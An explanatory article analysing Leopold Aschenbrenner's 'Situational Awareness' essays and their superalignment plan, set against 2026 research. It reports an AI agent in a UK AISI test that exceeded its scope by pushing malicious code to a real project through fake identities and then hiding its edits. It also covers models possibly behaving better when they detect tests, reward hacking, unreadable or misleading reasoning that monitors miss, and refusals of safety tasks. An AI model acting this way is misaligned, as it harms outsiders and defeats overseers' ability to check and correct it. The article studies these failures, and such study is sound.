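# Superalignment in "Situational Awareness": would a US lead under a government AGI project buy time to align superhuman AI?

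## What did the 2024 essays predict, and who wrote them?

Superalignment is the problem of making AI systems that are smarter than their human supervisors reliably do what their developers intend. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched a research team by that name in 2023. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the team, published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a 165-page series of essays. He forecast that AI would match human experts by about 2027 (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) and far surpass them by 2030 (superintelligence). He also predicted that the US government would take charge of the work in between.

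Aschenbrenner also argued in the essays that nobody knows how to control systems much smarter than people, and that the United States will have time to find out how only if it is well ahead of China and can keep its secrets. He thought that doing both would take a government project.

AI researchers usually say that a model has "situational awareness" when it has learned facts about its own circumstances, and they consider this a safety risk. In his title, Aschenbrenner applied the phrase to the few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco, who in his opinion understood how fast AI was moving.

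### The author

Aschenbrenner, who is from Germany, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated as valedictorian at 19, according to Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher...*, a Fortune profile for which he declined to comment. At Columbia he co-founded a chapter of effective altruism, a philosophical and charitable movement that is influential in AI safety. He also did some economics research, which shows in the essays' repeated use of growth models. He then worked for the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, until it collapsed along with Bankman-Fried's exchange in November 2022. Within months he was on OpenAI's Superalignment team, under the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike.

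OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that the company had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. They described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, the previous fall.

Two months later, Aschenbrenner told his side in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Transformer covered in *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. He said he had written an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" against foreign theft, and had sent it to a couple of board members after a major security incident. Human resources then gave him a formal warning, he said. When OpenAI fired him some months later, he said, it told him the memo was why he was being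 fired rather than warned again. He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security. He had removed the sensitive parts and sent it to three outside researchers for comment, which he called normal practice at the time. OpenAI reportedly objected to a line in it about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner said the company had already published a similar timetable.

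OpenAI denies that the memo led to his firing. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said that the company appreciated his concerns but that they "did not lead to his separation", in a New York Times story that The Star carried as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The story also confirmed that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and copied details about the design of its technology from an employee forum. Executives told the staff that April but did not inform the public or the FBI. His worry about security therefore had some basis, whatever the reason for his firing. The evidence about that reason is his own account of what OpenAI told him and the spokesperson's short denial.

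The Superalignment team dissolved within weeks of Aschenbrenner's departure, after Sutskever and Leike also left. When he published the essays, Aschenbrenner also started Situational Awareness LP, a hedge fund that buys shares in companies likely to gain from AGI, such as chipmakers and power producers, and bets against industries that could lag. Its first backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. By October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion, and it had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year.

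Some former colleagues told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had turned warnings about AI into a sales pitch. A friend, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, saw him as backing his convictions with his own money, and a spokesperson said that nearly all his net worth is in the fund. Both views can be right, since he profits if investors come to believe in fast progress and loses if the progress doesn't arrive. But the fund's returns are evidence about spending on chips and power, not about whether anyone can align a superintelligence.

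"Situational Awareness" was not made up entirely of Aschenbrenner's own ideas. An AI governance expert told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had written up, in an unusually readable form, what was already common wisdom inside the leading labs. The essays brought these ideas to a new audience. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, said he felt while reading that some general or national security official would read the document and conclude that it required action.

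### The essays in order

After a short introduction, each essay supplies a step that the next one uses.

- *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* extends past trends in computing power and algorithms to conclude that by 2027 models could plausibly do the job of an AI researcher.
- *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* adds the intelligence explosion: huge numbers of these systems take over AI research and pack a decade of progress into a year or less.
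- *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* covers the chips, data centers and electricity that all this needs, at a cost of many trillions of dollars.
- *IIIb. Lock Down the Labs* is about theft. China could wipe out the American advantage by copying a finished model or the methods for making one.
- *IIIc. Superalignment* sets out the control problem, which Aschenbrenner thinks people can solve but could easily botch in the middle of an intelligence explosion.
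- *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail* makes the case that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, that China can compete for it, and that a comfortable American lead is also what makes safety affordable.
- *IV. The Project* is the political forecast, in which the US government ends up running the AGI effort.
- *V. Parting Thoughts* names the resulting position "AGI realism" and sets it against two camps he rejects: the "doomers", who want to halt AI development, and the accelerationists, who in his view deny the risks.

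### How he gets his dates

The first essay measures growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Aschenbrenner counts OOMs of "effective compute", which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A method that gets the same result with a tenth of the computation adds one OOM, as would a computer ten times larger. Computing power and algorithmic efficiency had each been growing by about half an OOM a year.

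GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023) were 4.5 to 6 OOMs apart, and he compares the jump in ability to that from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. For the four years after GPT-4 he expects another 3 to 6 OOMs, with a best guess of about 5, or a factor of 100,000. The trend lines alone, at half an OOM a year from each of two sources, give only four. Reaching five takes either an unusually good run in algorithms or a training cluster costing $100 billion or more, which he calls plausible rather than likely. He also expects "unhobbling" gains from changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it a computer or letting it reason for longer before it answers. He expects these changes to turn chatbots into agents that can carry out a project on their own for weeks.

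Aschenbrenner's test for AGI is stricter than most. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) takes the term to mean AI that can do complex knowledge work at or above human level. Aschenbrenner wants a system that could "fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer", because automating that job would start the next stage. By his estimate, the computers of 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. He assumes that a million times more research effort would make algorithmic progress only ten times faster, because the automated researchers would have to share a limited supply of computing power for their experiments. At the usual rate of half an OOM a year, a tenfold speed-up would produce 5 OOMs of progress in one year. That would be another leap the size of GPT-2 to GPT-4, this time starting from expert level. The result would be superintelligence,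 which would be faster and more numerous than human experts and have ideas they could not follow.

He acknowledges that the last tenth of a researcher's job may be hard to automate for a while, and gives a slower, staged timeline for that case. Combined with the political forecast, the dates are as follows.

| Date | Forecast |
| --- | --- |
| 2025/26 | Models beat people with PhDs at raw problem-solving; AI brings large technology companies more than $100 billion a year |
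| 2026/27 | Early automated engineers speed up AI research by 1.5 to 2 times; the mood in Washington turns somber |
| End of 2027 | Models can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer |
| Late 2026 to 2028 | The government project gets under way |
| 2028/29 | The intelligence explosion, with research at ten times its former pace or more |
| 2030 | Superintelligence |

Aschenbrenner put wide error bars on this sequence, which he presented as the single most likely scenario for the decade. He wrote that there was "a very real chance things stall out" for lack of training data, since the leading models had already used up much of the internet. In the last essay, he conceded that he had almost certainly got important parts of the story wrong. The results so far are mixed and need separate treatment.

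### The Project

The name echoes the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb. In 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the possibility of a bomb. The government formed a committee, gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 and did little else for two years. In December 1941, with most of the relevant scientists convinced, it began a full-scale effort. Aschenbrenner expects AI to follow the same course, with officials responding late and clumsily until the evidence frightens them, then moving very fast. The trigger could be a demonstration that a model helps novices make bioweapons, or the discovery of Chinese spies in American AI labs.

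Aschenbrenner does not expect outright nationalization, though he considers it possible. He models the project on the Department of Defense's relationship with contractors such as Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The big cloud computing companies, the AI labs and the government might form a joint venture that is formally private but works as a national security program. The labs would merge into it more or less "voluntarily", a word he also puts in quotation marks when describing the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and work in a SCIF, a government facility for handling classified material.

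Aschenbrenner writes that Congress would spend trillions of dollars on the government AGI project, which he calls The Project, and he wants Congress to have a say in it. Congress and the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, but he suggests that the Senate confirm The Project's key officials. Private companies would take over civilian uses of the technology once the dangerous period was over, as they did with nuclear power and the jet airliner.

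Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States pursue AGI with an inner circle of allies. His precedent is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it without each other's consent. He would include Britain because Google DeepMind is based in London, Japan and South Korea because they help make chips, and the other NATO countries. All remaining countries, including dictatorships, would get an offer modeled on the nuclear nonproliferation regime, with a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for staying out of the race and accepting safety rules.

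Aschenbrenner says twice that his main claim here is descriptive. He predicts that the government will take over AGI development, whether anyone likes it or not, because no state would leave a weapon this important to a startup. He calls The Project inevitable, though that can only mean inevitable if AGI arrives roughly as he expects. He says that whether it will be any good is a separate, open question, and complains that hardly anyone has thought about how to organize it. The alignment argument depends on the answer, because the government could take control of AGI as he predicts and then run it too badly to improve safety.

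### Alignment, and how much he worries about it

Aschenbrenner uses "alignment" to mean the methods that let people "reliably control, steer, and trust AI systems". He treats whose values a system should have as a separate question. His more basic concern is whether developers can instill any rule at all, such as "don't lie" or "follow the law", and count on the system to obey it. He calls such rules side constraints.

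The standard method for aligning AI models in 2024 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model produces responses, people rate them, and further training reinforces the ones they rate highly. RLHF turned raw text predictors into usable assistants like ChatGPT. It depends on raters being able to tell good behavior from bad.

Aschenbrenner fears misalignment less than he fears new weapons of mass destruction, ruinous wars, or a dictatorship that uses superintelligence to make itself permanent. "I am not a doomer," he writes, and he calls misaligned superintelligence "probably not the biggest AI risk". Someone who thought loss of control was the greatest danger might accept a smaller lead over China in return for more caution. Aschenbrenner wants the lead first for its own sake, and regards the extra time for alignment as a further reason to have it.

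### The argument in five premises

He never lays out the alignment argument in one place. Assembled from the essays on security, superalignment, China and The Project, it comes to this:

1. **Current alignment methods fail on superhuman systems.** RLHF needs people who can judge what a model has done, and people will not be able to judge the work of something far smarter than they are.
2. **Near-term methods can align somewhat-superhuman systems.** These are the first automated AI researchers, which will beat humans in many fields but still resemble today's models. Aschenbrenner gives the existing lines of research "a pretty reasonable shot" at mostly working on them.
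3. **Those systems can do the remaining research.** He sees no way for humans to align a true superintelligence directly. Millions of trustworthy automated researchers could work it out, one generation of models at a time.
4. **This takes time, and only a lead provides it.** The leading country may have to stop for six months at a critical point, or give a large share of its computing power to alignment. With a two-year lead over China it could afford to. With two months, he thinks, it would race ahead regardless.
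5. **Only a government project can protect the lead and use it well.** A finished model is a large file of numbers, its weights, and whoever copies the file has the model. Aschenbrenner is sure that private companies cannot keep it from a determined Chinese effort. He is much less sure of the rest, and writes that he is "not confident that a government project would be competent" to make the safety decisions, only that startups under commercial pressure would be worse.

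## How do the essays propose to align AI systems smarter than their overseers?

In the superalignment essay of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that RLHF could fail because it relies on human raters. He imagines a superhuman system that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has just invented. A human rater asked whether the code contains a security backdoor would have no idea, so the rater couldn't mark a backdoor down and training wouldn't discourage it. Aschenbrenner saw early signs of this problem in 2024. Labs already had to hire expert software engineers to rate ChatGPT's code, and pay for raters had risen from a few dollars an hour to about $100 an hour for graduate-level science questions.

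His other example shows how a system might learn to misbehave. A company uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to teach a language model to run a business, judging each attempt by how much money the model has made after a year. This training strengthens whatever strategies succeed. Lying, fraud and hacking can all be profitable, so the model may learn them although nobody intended it to. The company would want side constraints to prevent this, but its raters would have to spot the fraud before they could penalize it.

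Aschenbrenner doesn't claim that disaster must follow, since the bad habits might be minor or the systems might never develop long-term goals. But he also thinks it plausible that they would learn to behave well only while people were watching.

The examples describe separate problems, although each makes the other worse. An agent can learn to cheat even on tasks its overseers fully understand. Aschenbrenner wrote that RLHF "works very well" for adding side constraints to the systems of 2024, and he expected it to break down when systems became smarter than their raters. Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns agents whose conduct people can still follow, so it is more relevant to the money-making agent than to the invented programming language.

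### The research bets

Aschenbrenner compares people directly aligning a superintelligence to a first grader supervising someone with a doctorate. Aligning the first automated AI researchers would be more like a smart high schooler supervising the same person. He lists several lines of research that together might bridge this smaller gap.

The simplest proposal relies on judging work being easier than doing it. Aschenbrenner might need months or years to write a paper, but only a couple of hours to judge someone else's. If a lab had teams of experts spend a long time evaluating every example, they would catch a lot of misconduct, even from a system somewhat smarter than they are. He admits that this advantage is limited, since GPT-2 or even GPT-3 could not have reliably detected misconduct by GPT-4.

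Scalable oversight gives human raters AI assistants to help them check a model's work. A person who would never find a bug in a million lines of code can check one if an assistant points to line 394,894. Researchers have proposed several versions, including debates between AI systems in front of a human judge and models that critique other models' work. Aschenbrenner expects this to help a lot when the work is merely too long or too intricate for people to check. He is less hopeful about work that uses ideas people don't have, which he compares to a model inventing quantum physics while its overseers know only Newtonian physics.

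Where developers can't check a model's answers, Aschenbrenner relies on generalization. They would train the model to be honest on questions they can check and hope that it stays honest on the rest. Similarly, RLHF with ratings only on English conversations also tends to produce good behavior in French and Spanish. Aschenbrenner adds that a superhuman model that breaks the law presumably knows it is doing so, so developers would only have to get it to apply a concept it already has. He concedes that the experiments he worked on closed some of the gap between supervisor and student, but "certainly not all".

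Interpretability means looking inside a model to find out what it is doing. The most ambitious form would reverse-engineer the whole network, which Aschenbrenner fears may be as intractable as reverse-engineering the human brain. He considers it a moonshot and leaves it out of his default plan. He is more optimistic about methods that look for one thing, such as a "lie detector" that identifies the parts of the network that are active when a model lies. Researchers had already located where one model stored the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and had edited it so that the model placed the tower in Rome. He worries that most of these methods require someone to know the right answers, which nobody will know for superhuman systems.

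He also thought the first AGIs would probably reason in written English, known as a chain of thought, which overseers could read. He called this approach "criminally underrated". But the text might drift into a shorthand that people can't read, or might not reflect how the model reached its answer. He was nearly certain that superintelligence would reason in something more efficient than English.

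Aschenbrenner's last bet is adversarial testing, in which developers try to provoke every kind of failure in the lab before it happens outside. They might also plant a fault in a model to see whether their safety training removes it. In early work on such "sleeper agents", the planted behavior sometimes survived. Aschenbrenner thought the measurement of alignment was in its infancy and ranked improving it among the most urgent work, because without better measurement nobody would know during an intelligence explosion whether it was safe to continue.

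### The weak-to-strong experiment

Aschenbrenner helped carry out the best-known test of the generalization bet while he was at OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a team that also included Leike and Sutskever, could not study people supervising superhuman models, since there weren't any. They put a small model in the place of the human and a large model in the place of the superhuman system. All their models belonged to the GPT-4 family and differed by up to seven OOMs in training compute, with the small ones roughly as capable as GPT-2. The procedure had three steps:

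1. Train the small model on correct answers, then have it label a fresh set of examples. Its accuracy is the *weak performance*.
2. Train the large model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. Its accuracy is the *weak-to-strong performance*.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the *strong ceiling*, which stands for everything the large model can do on the task.

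The team's measure of success was the fraction of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak performance)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the student gets 75%, and the ceiling is 90%. The student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so it has recovered half the gap. If it had only matched its supervisor, it would have recovered none of the gap.

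It is not obvious that the figure should ever be above zero, because training rewards the student for copying the supervisor's labels, including the errors. The hope was that a large model has already learned from large amounts of text what makes an answer right, so the weak labels would only have to indicate which task to do. Burns and colleagues tried three kinds of task: 22 language benchmarks on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment; finding the best move in chess puzzles; and reward modeling, the step in RLHF where a model learns to predict which of two ChatGPT responses people prefer.

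| Task | Gap recovered by training on weak labels alone | What improved it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors; often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors; up to 40% or more when the models were close in size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
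| Reward modeling | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Additional training without labels, though a large gap remained |

On the language benchmarks, the best remedy was an extra term in the training objective that let the student keep its own answer when it disagreed with the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it made results slightly worse for the smaller students.

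The method used on chess is closer to what Aschenbrenner wants automated researchers to do. A small model labeled examples for a slightly larger one, which labeled examples for the next, and so on up to the largest. Several small steps recovered more than one big step. But the method brought only small gains on the language benchmarks and none on reward modeling.

Reward modeling had the worst results, and it matters most here because it is part of how companies align their models. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They also found that the student learned its supervisor's mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker, the student's accuracy rose at first, then fell before the end of its first pass through the training data. Stopping at the peak would have helped, but finding the peak required the correct answers,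 which nobody would have when aligning a superhuman model. The mathematical analysis in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) points the same way. In its bounds, the limits come mainly from the quality of the weak supervisor and the training objective, and the strong model should not train on weak labels for too long.

The team listed two ways in which its setup may have been too easy. Future models will have learned a lot about how people think, so they may imitate a human supervisor's errors more easily than these students imitated a small model's. The students were also trained on text by humans who could do the tasks well, and no such text will exist for superhuman work. On the other hand, this was an early attempt with simple methods, and larger students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller students did. I take the results as good evidence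 that weak supervision can draw out knowledge a strong model already has, but as weak evidence that it can do so for the judgments alignment depends on.

### Does training generalize benignly?

Aschenbrenner was optimistic partly because he thought deep learning generalizes "surprisingly benignly", so that a model often does what its developers meant. He warned against assuming this would hold for vastly superhuman systems. But the main counterexample comes from ordinary models, which generalize just as readily from bad training data.

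Developers fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a small, specialized set of data. If the data contain one narrow kind of bad conduct, such as insecure code, the model can start to misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) includes a clear case.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on risky financial data. The share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and the model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers partly undid the damage by finding the pattern of internal activity that corresponded to honesty in the original model and strengthening it in the fine-tuned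 one. The honesty score rose to between 74.6% and 79.4%, higher than before the fine-tuning, but more than a fifth of the answers were still misaligned.

This partly supports the essays. The corrupted model still had a usable concept of honesty, as Aschenbrenner supposed, and a simple "top-down" method could find it. But correcting one trait did not fix the others.

Other work in 2026 suggested that the effect is more orderly than it first appeared. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misconduct is broad but uneven across questions. They could partly predict which questions a model would answer badly after the narrow fine-tuning by examining its internal activity beforehand. Aschenbrenner had asked for this kind of science, which would tell developers in advance when generalization will fail. But changing the training schedule did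 not give them a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that two models with the same overall rate of misconduct may misbehave in entirely different ways, so a single figure can mislead.

The researchers in these experiments deliberately chose bad training data. Human raters judging work they don't fully understand would approve some bad work among much that is good, and a few such mistakes might not corrupt a model to the same degree. Still, the findings suggest that if raters miss a particular kind of misconduct often enough, the harm may spread beyond the task where they missed it.

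### An agent that ignored the limits

In July 2026 an AI model attacked strangers on the internet during a safety test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The test measured how well models could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organizations that had nothing to do with the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

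In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project on GitHub. It created several fake identities to press the project's volunteer maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. They had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it wasn't yet clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. A mistake in some prompts made the task look impossible to solve within its scope, but the institute reported that in other runs the agent had everything it needed for the intended solution and still behaved this way. According to Anthropic's *An alignment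 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs.

Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were "personas" belonging to the exercise. If that was an honest mistake, the problem would be a badly labeled test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, checked this for the institute by replaying the attack in a simulator with no internet connection. Long tasks produce more text than a model can process at once, so the software periodically has the model summarize its progress and continue from the summary. The team took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code, added up to 16 facts showing that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and let the model continue. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would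 hurt anyone.

After about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 facts, it continued the attack in every sample. When the team also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 samples.

The model's justifications were poor. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 cited a file that the project kept for AI coding assistants as evidence of a simulation in 90% of its answers, though many human programmers keep such files. In 12% of its answers, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated and the attack could go on. Less capable Anthropic models made such arguments less often, so a lack of ability does not explain them.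 The team calls the pattern "motivated reasoning".

Anthropic judged the incident more harshly as details emerged. In August, the company said the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely, as reported in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By October, it was describing severe overreach and dishonesty, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026).

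A volunteer maintainer could see that this conduct was wrong, so recognizing it did not take superhuman insight. Side constraints therefore failed in an agent that people could still understand, earlier than Aschenbrenner's account of RLHF would suggest, although he did list an agent committing fraud among the isolated incidents he expected. The findings also complicate his argument that a lawbreaking model must already know that it is breaking the law. Mythos 5 gave the right answer when the researchers asked, and then attacked anyway. Weak-to-strong methods are a way to elicit what a strong model knows, but developers would still have to get the model to act on that knowledge. They would presumably do this by building it into a reward model, and the 2023 methods did worst at reward modeling.

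Mythos 5 was the most extreme case, but five other models in the same replays also often continued the attack in circumstances where they said it would harm a real person. The size of this gap between what models said and what they did depended on the wording of the question. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in Mythos 5 and two other Anthropic models, and slight or absent in the rest. All of this evidence comes from hacking exercises, where models are told to attack something, and the team makes no claim about how often models would overstep in other kinds of work.

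### Oversight, readable reasoning and testing in 2026

The July attack gives some support to the idea that evaluating is easier than generating. The maintainer spotted the malicious code, and a member of the public who suspected it opened it in an isolated environment. But UK AISI considered the margin narrow in several cases because it depended on individuals being alert. Their skill would not have helped against code they could not read.

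Scalable oversight has become everyday practice, at least in its simplest form. Järviniemi and colleagues had one Claude model, Opus 5, run their simulations and classify the results. After Anthropic's models reached real systems during tests by an outside partner, the company had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged, more than any team of people could read. Claude found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. But the AI reviewers were looking for conduct that a person would recognize at once, such as an intrusion into someone's computer. That is the "quantitative" part of the problem, where Aschenbrenner expected assistants to do well. These cases don't show whether an assistant can help people judge ideas they cannot follow.

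Readable chains of thought have been as useful as Aschenbrenner hoped. Järviniemi and colleagues write that they could not have understood the incident without them. But they also found that, depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. And a model that wrongly concludes its targets are simulated leaves a record that looks innocent. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company's monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's faulty reasoning justified what it was doing. Aschenbrenner had worried that models might invent explanations after the fact, but in this case the model gave its mistaken explanation in plain English before it acted.

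The results of adversarial testing are harder to interpret. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed sabotage, though two models often refused safety-related tasks. In November 2025 UK AISI still described tests for misalignment as nascent, because it is harder to establish what a model would do than what it can do.

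After the July incident, the institute built 100 simulated hacking challenges and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Share of runs with an attempted delivery |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

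GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, but its reasoning shows that it mostly held back because it saw practical obstacles, and only sometimes because an attack would be wrong. OpenAI's models attacked more often with each generation, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra also wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32% may not reflect what it would do on the real internet.

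Anthropic's later models look much better than Mythos 5, which may be because their training improved or because they realized that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, and the newer models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement is real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the company and the institute disagree on this point. If models behave better because they recognize the test, developers can no longer find every failure in the lab first, as Aschenbrenner's plan requires before each new generation.

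### Training on outcomes

Because of his worry about the money-making agent, Aschenbrenner wanted labs to avoid long-horizon reinforcement learning based on outcomes for as long as possible. He thought imitation learning, in which a model copies examples, was relatively safe, while outcome-based training seemed much more likely to give models undesirable long-term goals. He also advised against training models on the signals from interpretability and monitoring tools, since the models might learn to get around those tools.

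Aschenbrenner's forecast was hard to reconcile with the advice about outcomes, because he expected reinforcement learning to produce the agents of 2027. Labs moved toward outcome-based training within months of the essays. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and China's DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Both companies used reinforcement learning to teach their models to reason, and DeepSeek rewarded R1 for correct final answers to problems that a computer could check. A math problem is a much shorter task than running a business for a year, so this was outcome-based training without the long horizon. Companies have mostly not disclosed how much they have since lengthened the tasks on which they reward their agents. Järviniemi and colleagues worked closely with Anthropic on the July incident but still lacked the details of how it had trained Mythos 5.

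The team's hypothesis resembles the essays' fraud example. Training may have favored models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, whether or not the evidence supports it. Such a model would not need any wish to deceive, because it would have learned that treating an obstacle as unreal tends to lead to success. The team calls its evidence relatively indirect, and only researchers with access to the training process could settle the matter.

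Reward hacking is a related and better documented habit. A model hacks its reward when it gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend, for instance by tampering with a test instead of passing it. In July 2026, UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reported cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations. People had designed these tasks and could check them, which is the easy end of the problem. Evaluations don't reinforce cheating, but training does if nobody notices it.

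Monitoring has also had at least one lapse. In a blog post, *UK Government Confirms AI That Completes Corporate Network Attacks Autonomously*, the developer Basckeira says Anthropic disclosed that the code assigning rewards to an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had access to the model's chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes. The error doesn't prove that the model learned to tidy up its reasoning. But Aschenbrenner wanted labs to rule out this kind of exposure in advance, and it makes the chain of thought somewhat less trustworthy as evidence.

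### Superdefense

Aschenbrenner assumes that alignment will sometimes fail and wants other protections to keep a failure from becoming a catastrophe. These protections, which he calls superdefense, consist of very strict security around the systems, constant monitoring with help from more trusted AI models, and limits on dangerous abilities, such as leaving biology and chemistry out of the training data. He expects superdefense to provide a margin for error with the first automated researchers, but not to contain a true superintelligence.

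UK AISI drew a similar lesson after its test environment failed to prevent harm in July. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Its security team learned of the attack when general monitoring picked up unusual traffic leaving the system. The institute has since been adding monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a test.

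## Can AI systems be trusted to finish the alignment research?

Behind these defenses, the automated researchers would take over the alignment work. In *Situational Awareness* the handover goes roughly like this:

1. The developers align the first automated researchers, using the research bets above, and confirm that they can trust them.
2. They run millions of copies, and put a large share of their computing power behind alignment instead of more capable models.
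3. The copies find a way to align the next generation, along with better ways to measure misalignment.
4. People decide whether to build that generation. Aschenbrenner wants "extremely high confidence" in the alignment methods before each further OOM, and thinks the decision should eventually be as serious as launching a military operation.
5. The new generation takes over the research, and the cycle starts again.

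Aschenbrenner puts no number on "extremely high confidence", but the cycle has to run several times, so small chances of error add up. He forecasts about five OOMs of progress in the year of the intelligence explosion. If developers gave one approval per OOM, and each independently had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all five were right would be about 77%. The developers would also have only about ten weeks between approvals.

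### OpenAI's Superalignment team

Most of this plan comes from the team Aschenbrenner worked on. Sutskever and Leike announced the team in July 2023 and said it would build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it with large amounts of computing power to align superintelligence step by step. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems, and OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had already secured.

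The four years would have ended in mid-2027, but the team lasted less than one. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month that OpenAI had never given the team its promised fifth. This counts against the plan, because step 2 requires a lab to make the same kind of sacrifice on a much larger scale, in the middle of a race. Aschenbrenner acknowledged the problem, writing that no lab had yet shown much willingness to sacrifice other goals for safety.

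Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who both worked on the weak-to-strong experiment, moved to Anthropic and continued the research there, trying to get AI agents to do alignment research.

### Honesty, metrics and time

Aschenbrenner had two doubts of his own about the handover. First, the automated researchers might not be honest. The developers would depend on their reports about alignment without being sure that the researchers themselves were aligned. Second, automated alignment research might fall behind automated capabilities research even if a lab gave both the same resources. A lab that wants a more capable model can train it, run a benchmark and see whether the score went up, but alignment has fewer measurements that anyone trusts. An international race would also tempt the lab to give alignment fewer resources.

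Aschenbrenner imagines how this might go inside a lab. The staff have caught a system misbehaving in a test and adjusted the training until it stopped. The automated researchers tell them that the alignment metrics look good, but nobody really understands why. China has just stolen the weights, so the staff persuade themselves to go ahead.

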